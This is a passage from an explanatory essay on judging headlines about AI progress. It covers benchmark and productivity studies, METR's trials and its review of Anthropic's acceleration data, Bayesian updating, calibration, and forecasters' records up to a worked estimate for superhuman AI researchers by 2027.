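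When the index appeared in late 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects. The Decoder gives the later figure as 16.1% and says the two results were eight months apart. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so the rise doesn't measure the models alone, although what matters to a client is how well the model and scaffold work together.

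Journalists could accurately report the same result as "AI fails at five out of six freelance jobs" or "AI's success at freelance jobs rises sixfold". Clients who want to hire an AI today need the first headline, but forecasters also need the second.

### What happened to programmers' output

AI has moved furthest into daily work in programming, where researchers can count what people produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

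The firm's code changes doubled in number, while the share later reversed stayed constant. This is good evidence against the fear that AI merely lets programmers produce bad code faster, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much useful software. Developers told to double their number of changes can split one change into two, and a change that nobody reverses may still add little. The firm also had about twice as many reversals to deal with.

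Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not increase to match. At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release. Some of the extra work may have made each release better. But people still have to review the code, test it and decide what to build, and faster coding alone does not speed up those steps.

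An accurate headline about any one of these measures can therefore lead readers to a wrong conclusion. For example, "AI doubles programmers' output" is true of pull requests at one firm but would be false of releases in the other study.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

A randomised trial avoids some of the problems with counting output. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks on large projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time.

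The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The most durable result is this gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times, because it is a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them. A company can report such an estimate accurately and still be wrong about the time saved.

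The slowdown itself applied to a narrow group. These developers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from an assistant that did not, and METR warned against generalising to other developers or later tools. It began a second round in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
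| Later round, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later round, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later estimates are too uncertain to show that AI saved time, and they probably understate any saving. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are likely to be the tasks where it helps most. METR concluded that AI was probably saving more time than in early 2025 but that its data were a poor measure of how much, and began redesigning the experiment.

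*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists related threats to such trials, including people in the control group who secretly use AI and companies that update the model partway through. It recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of model, task and user. Researchers will find it harder to recruit a fair comparison group as people become less willing to work without AI, so randomized trials, the best kind of evidence, may become rarer while demand for them grows.

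### Claims that AI can't do something

Underestimating AI can mislead a forecaster as badly as overestimating it. When ARC Prize (2026) announced a competition prize in the summer, it described its ARC-AGI-3 games as still "hard for today's AI". This was correct at the time, since the best verified score was under 8%, but it was out of date by early September. Anyone who had taken the March scores of under 1% as a sign that the games would stay hard for AI for years was wrong within six months.

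ARC Prize had also expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games, because it might succeed only by trying far more moves. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize published this as a failed prediction.

Scores also rose sharply on ARC-AGI-2, an older test that uses puzzles instead of games. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%, and the best commercial model at the time scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. A year later, Faisal reported a winning score of 91.25%. Mantell and Stewart describe a similar change in the strategy video game Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty.

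People also keep citing old failures long after newer results have replaced them. In November 2026, a reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues wrote that the best agent could automate 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, though the figure had reached about 16% months earlier. Researchers do this too. Mondal and Bhardwaj write in the present tense that code-generation systems introduce security flaws in nearly 40% of their solutions. That figure comes from 2021 experiments with an early version of GitHub Copilot, on tasks chosen because they invite such flaws. The result was sound for that product but is poor evidence about a model released in 2026.

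Some sceptical predictions do hold up. Marcus called GPT-6 Astra impressive on the day it came out, but predicted many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). A long-standing critic of the field, he also complained that OpenAI had given early access to enthusiasts and not to sceptics. Epoch AI's tests in October and November bore out his prediction about open-ended work. It held up better than most claims about what AI cannot do because it concerned a kind of task rather than a score. Low scores on tasks that can be marked quickly and automatically are the least likely to last.

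A report of failure is most useful when it gives the date, the model and the setup. "GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard setup in July 2026" is still true, although the broader claim that "AI can't play unfamiliar games" was no longer true by September.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Companies also sometimes understate progress. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models that covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reviewed the report and judged that it understated the acceleration. In November METR published its own assessment, based on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

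Companies have different incentives in launch announcements and risk reports, because high scores attract customers while evidence of rapid acceleration can lead to calls for costly precautions. Nobody has shown that these incentives explain Anthropic's understatement, which could also have come from measuring something cautiously while it was changing quickly. But Anthropic's claim was already below METR's estimate, so readers who automatically discount everything a company publishes would have ended up further from that estimate.

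Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping such evidence from competitors. Outsiders can't check whether the tasks were typical of Anthropic's research, how METR separated the contribution of AI from that of extra staff, computing power and human ideas, or how sensitive the factor of two is to those choices. They have to rely on METR's judgement on these points.

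METR's review is still much better than relying on the company alone. METR saw the data, publicly disagreed with Anthropic's earlier account, and disclosed that the published version lacked the most informative parts. A second evaluator with the same access could test the estimate without publishing anything that would help competitors.

Press coverage made the estimate sound firmer and broader. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) shortened it to a statement about Anthropic's pace and dropped the restriction to well-specified tasks. The same newsletter led with a proof of an 18-year-old conjecture in quantum computing, found by a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model. As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, outsiders can check the proof but not how often the model fails at such problems.

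## Turning the track record into probabilities

To use this record, a forecaster has to turn it into probabilities, such as a 74% chance that a diagnostic system will work at a second hospital. Deciding exactly what each probability refers to takes more care than the arithmetic, which is simple.

### Three questions about one headline

When OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a reader might have wanted to know whether the released model would match that score, whether any system would reach it by a certain date, or whether such models would be useful to mathematicians. The released o3 scored about 10%, but the best score by any model was 40.7% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Neither score measures how much the models helped mathematicians.

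A failed replication is strong evidence against the system that failed, but it may say very little about the next one. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every four months and each has a 20% chance of managing some task. The chance that at least one of the next six will manage it is

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

If the first of them fails, five remain, and the chance falls only to 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

This calculation treats the failures as unrelated, so the forecaster needs to know why the first system failed. A badly chosen cut-off or slow clinic software is no reason to doubt a later model. But if developers trained a sepsis alarm on billing codes that don't match the real illness, a better model trained on the same codes will probably have the same problem.

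A promised benefit depends on several things going right. For example, a system might have a 74% chance of working at a new hospital, a 50% chance that staff will use it regularly if it works, and a 40% chance that regular use will improve patients' health. The chance of a benefit is then 0.74 × 0.50 × 0.40, or about 15%. These figures are invented, but the chance of regular use can easily be low. Staff at the Beijing eye clinic initially used an accurate system in under 4% of examinations.

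### Base rates and Bayes' rule

There is no base rate for AI headlines, meaning no figure for the share of similar past claims that turned out to be true. The nearest substitute comes from disease studies covered by newspapers, 49% of which were confirmed by later research. That figure is only a rough starting point for AI.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability once a test result arrives:

P(true | pass) = P(true) × P(pass | true) ÷ [P(true) × P(pass | true) + P(false) × P(pass | false)]

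The vertical bar means "given", so P(pass | true) is the chance that a true claim passes the test. Suppose 90% of true claims pass external validation and 30% of false ones do. A false claim could pass by luck, or because the outside data have the same flaw as the original data.

Of 1,000 headlines, 490 are true and 510 are false. Of these, 441 of the true ones and 153 of the false ones pass the test. So 74% of the 594 headlines that pass are true, compared with 12% (49) of the 406 that fail.

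The same calculation is quicker with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A pass multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 30 = 3 and a failure divides them by 70 ÷ 10 = 7, so a failure changes this forecaster's odds by a larger factor.

| Starting probability | After a pass | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 25% | 2% |
| 34% | 61% | 7% |
| 49% | 74% | 12% |
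| 70% | 88% | 25% |
| 90% | 96% | 56% |

The 34% row uses the confirmation rate for first studies in the newspaper sample. A surprising claim that starts with a 10% chance of being true is still probably false after passing one external test.

Every example in the next table starts at 49%, but the evidence varies. The percentages are again invented, except those for the best of three tests, which follow from the earlier assumptions.

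| Evidence | How often true claims produce it | How often false claims produce it | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A second newspaper repeats the announcement | 80% | 80% | 49% |
| Good internal test | 95% | 80% | 53% |
| Best of three external tests is a pass | 99.9% | 65.7% | 59% |
| Single external test is a pass | 90% | 30% | 74% |
| Outside team confirms it prospectively | 85% | 10% | 89% |
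| Single external test is a failure | 10% | 70% | 12% |

The most valuable tests are those that false claims rarely pass. If only 10% of false claims passed external validation, a pass would raise the probability that a claim is true to 90%. If instead every true claim passed and 30% of false ones did too, a pass would raise it to only 76%.

The "best of three" row shows how a company can weaken good evidence by reporting it selectively. A false claim has a 70% chance of failing one test but only a 0.7³ ≈ 34% chance of failing all three independent tests. If the company announces whichever test went well, readers learn much less than they think.

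A missing result can also be evidence. Suppose a company is known to have tested its product at a second hospital, and companies publish 80% of their passes but 20% of their failures. If no result appears, the probability that the product passed falls from 49% to 19%. It should fall less if the company may never have run the test.

Each confirmation multiplies the odds again only if its errors are unrelated to those of the others. More than a dozen papers reused the flawed counts from the study of cancer microbes, so their agreement added little evidence.

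### Discounting a reported effect

Forecasters often need to estimate how much performance will drop, as well as whether a result will hold up. Based on the reviews of external validation, a diagnostic system with a reported AUROC of 0.90 will probably lose a little under 0.05 at another hospital and score about 0.85. About a quarter of the systems in the largest review lost 0.10 or more, so the chance that this system scores 0.80 or less is roughly one in four.

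Those losses are the drop from the published internal score to the external one, so they already include the correction for a lucky first result. A forecaster who discounts for luck and then subtracts 0.05 corrects for luck twice.

A lead over doctors or an older system needs a different calculation:

estimated lead = average lead + w × (reported lead − average lead)

Here the average is the mean lead of similar systems, and w is the share of a lead expected to remain in a retest. It equals the variance in true leads divided by the total variance. Suppose a system beats radiologists by 0.03 in AUROC. Similar systems match radiologists on average, their true leads have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the test's random error has the same standard deviation. Then w is 0.5 and the estimated lead is 0.015. If errors are normally distributed, there is a 76% chance that the system is better than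 radiologists.

Testing four times as many patients would halve the chance error. If the reported lead in the larger test were still 0.03, w would be 0.8, the estimated lead would be 0.024, and the chance that the system is better would be 96%.

This formula corrects for luck but not for an unfair comparison. It would barely shrink Microsoft's 60-point lead over doctors who had no references, but the lead fell to 47 points when the doctors were allowed to look things up.

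### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 70% of the claims they rate at 70% turn out to be true. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Claim | Outcome | Always 50% | Bold forecaster | Careful forecaster |
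| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | True | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| B | True | 50% | 100% | 70% |
| C | False | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| D | False | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.075 |

The bold forecaster got three of the four claims right but did no better than someone who always said 50%, because the penalty for one completely confident mistake was so large. The person who always said 50% was perfectly calibrated, since half the claims were true, but those forecasts didn't help distinguish the true claims from the false ones. Four claims are far too few to judge anyone's calibration.

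Group forecasts are fairly well calibrated on most subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecasts in the analysis generally matched how often events happened, but the exceptions included some highly consequential subjects.

### How well people have forecast AI progress

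In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on four benchmarks. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of exam questions, predicting 57% when the result was about 68%. In both cases they had assigned very little probability to a score that high.

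The MATH record appeared on the day the question closed. The forecasters would have looked much more accurate if it had come a day later, so judging them by a single deadline can be harsh. They were too pessimistic about MATH, but they somewhat overestimated progress on resisting images designed to fool AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events in general). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to AI developments that later happened.

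| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% on the Olympiad question has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. The same groups had been too optimistic about green technology, expecting much cheaper hydrogen and far more carbon capture by 2024 than actually occurred. So general caution about new technology doesn't explain their mistakes on AI.

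Across all 38 resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. Practice may also help. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt found that the 2023 results for MATH and MMLU fell well within the ranges he had predicted. His range for MATH in 2024 also left more room for a very high score than the tournament participants' ranges, which he attributed mainly to having practised calibration more.

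The 421 people who forecast 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest did better on benchmarks. They were mostly AI enthusiasts or worriers, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's analysis compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3's announcement) | 40% | 40.7% |
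| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55% (71.7% after o3's announcement) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, since OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

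The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May round. Respondents forecast the longest software task that a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

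The panel expected much slower progress over the long range. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's midpoint estimate for the date was 2050. The panel's demanding definition of AGI required a commercial system that beats highly skilled professionals at almost all economically useful desk work, at no more than five times their cost.

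In a later round, experts put the chance that AI would be involved in a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by the middle of the century, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). We can't yet use people's accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose estimate to believe, because in the 2022 tournament that accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-term risk.

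AI systems can now supply a second opinion on many forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question on general questions in mid-2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. Choosing good bots still matters, because a team of all 274 did far worse.

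### Misses by sceptics and enthusiasts

Sceptical forecasts have been furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares this estimate with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026. Todd, who writes about AGI, had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

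AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a list compiled by enthusiasts, had settled five prominent predictions by September. Only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median AI researcher: a major open mathematics problem solved around 2054 | OpenAI published a computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026 | Too slow |
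| Superforecasters: 2.3% for Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Gold-medal performance in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer: radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Radiologists are still reading scans | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | Missed the deadline | Too fast |
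| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed the deadline | Too fast |

The sceptics' worst errors were on tests with definite answers, while the enthusiasts' were mostly about AI replacing people at work. Revenue is an exception to this pattern, because it depends on real customers, yet even the enthusiasts underestimated it.

One in five is a poor base rate because the ledger is deliberately limited to the loudest predictions. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives results for a larger set of 69 annual predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting only full hits, the success rate is 48%. However, many of the predictions concern deals or laws, and the report's own team grades them. The team counted a prediction that an AI song would reach the top ten of a major chart as a hit, citing evidence that included a song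 that reached number 27 in Germany.

Todd found that leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, while most others expected slower progress than occurred. He suggests that readers would have done pretty well by expecting what those leaders promised in six months to take between six and 18. This rule is useful for recent claims about capability, but it is based on only 18 months of unusually fast progress. Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Adding a fixed correction to every forecast would be risky because the direction of the error can change.

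### The dispute over the right comparison group

The main objection to starting at 49%, or to using the record of diagnostic AI at all, is that old systems are the wrong comparison group for frontier models. A model trained on one hospital's scans can fail at another hospital with a different scanner. A general-purpose model has learned from a vast range of material and can often handle a change of task, and a better version may follow within months. The objection is stronger because people who expected AI to progress slowly have repeatedly been wrong.

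The usual reply is that new models also do better on tests than at work. Benchmarks tend to have clear instructions and quick feedback, while a real research project may involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Epoch AI quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models have become impressive at the rate optimists predicted but useful only at the rate pessimists predicted. Later evidence fits this: a certified medical language model gave doctors no better diagnoses than ordinary search did, and in November 2026 none of six recent models met Epoch AI's employee standard on any of its work tasks.

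The best counterargument is that customers increased their spending on the leading companies almost fivefold in 2025, which would be odd if the products were of little use. But some of those customers are experimenting or following competitors, and revenue doesn't measure whether patients live longer or firms produce more.

The old track record of diagnostic AI is a poor guide to what some AI will be able to do by 2028, and recent benchmark trends are much better. The diagnostic record is still a reasonable guide to whether a particular medical product will score as well at another hospital, especially if the developers tested it on a narrow group of patients. For benefits in use, the best comparison is with recent trials and deployments of language models, though there are few of them.

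Good tests also make the dispute less important. Suppose one forecaster starts at 49% and another, who thinks frontier models deserve more credit, starts at 80%. One pass in the illustrative external test moves them to 74% and 92%. A second, independent pass moves them to 90% and 97%, narrowing the gap from 31 points to about 8.

### A headline about superintelligence in 2027

On 19 November 2026 Nextgov published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline continued "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The word "may" makes the claim nearly impossible to disprove, since even a 1% chance would justify it. A forecaster first needs a version that defines superintelligent AI and gives a date and a probability.

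Lifland, Halstead and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they say they now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could hire the best people in the world. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

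The next step is to find the evidence behind the change. It was mainly METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues' figure for the acceleration due to AI follows approximately from these two numbers:

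1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Applying the same 80% guess to the range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives a range of 1.1 to 2.5. At the low end, AI would hardly be speeding up research. The estimate also comes from one company's data, and no second evaluator appears to have repeated it.

The forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress and then underestimated it within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that their forecasts had barely changed in August, when even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing all this, but they should attach wide margins of error to their new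 dates.

Bayes' rule can help show how far the METR report should move other people's forecasts. Suppose such a report is five times as likely if a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2027 as if one won't. A more skeptical reader might put the ratio at only 2.5, because the estimate could be too high or the trend might not last.

| Probability before the report | If five times as likely | If 2.5 times as likely |
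| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 36% | 22% |
| 30% | 68% | 52% |

Readers who agree about the report can still disagree about 2027 because they started with different probabilities. A forecaster who shares the expert panel's long timelines might start near 2%. Someone closer to Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's most bullish forecaster, might start at 30%. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

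Updating again for every expert who changes their mind would be a mistake. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano among the people with new predictions after the METR report. Their judgement adds something, but much of their agreement comes from a single piece of evidence.

A starting probability of 10% seems reasonable for someone who weighs both the fast benchmark trends and the slower record in real work. That person should now put the probability between 22% and 36%, which is high enough to justify urgent preparation but lower than the project's "likely". An independent estimate of the speed-up at a second company would be the most useful new evidence. Models that could complete Epoch AI's own research tasks as well as its staff would also be a good reason to raise the probability.

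Whether such an AI would bring the benefits its developers promise is a separate question. Lifland and colleagues expect that companies won't be able to make it safe in time, and they want development paused or substantially slowed. If that happens, their forecast for 2027 can't be tested, because it assumes no deliberate slowdown.
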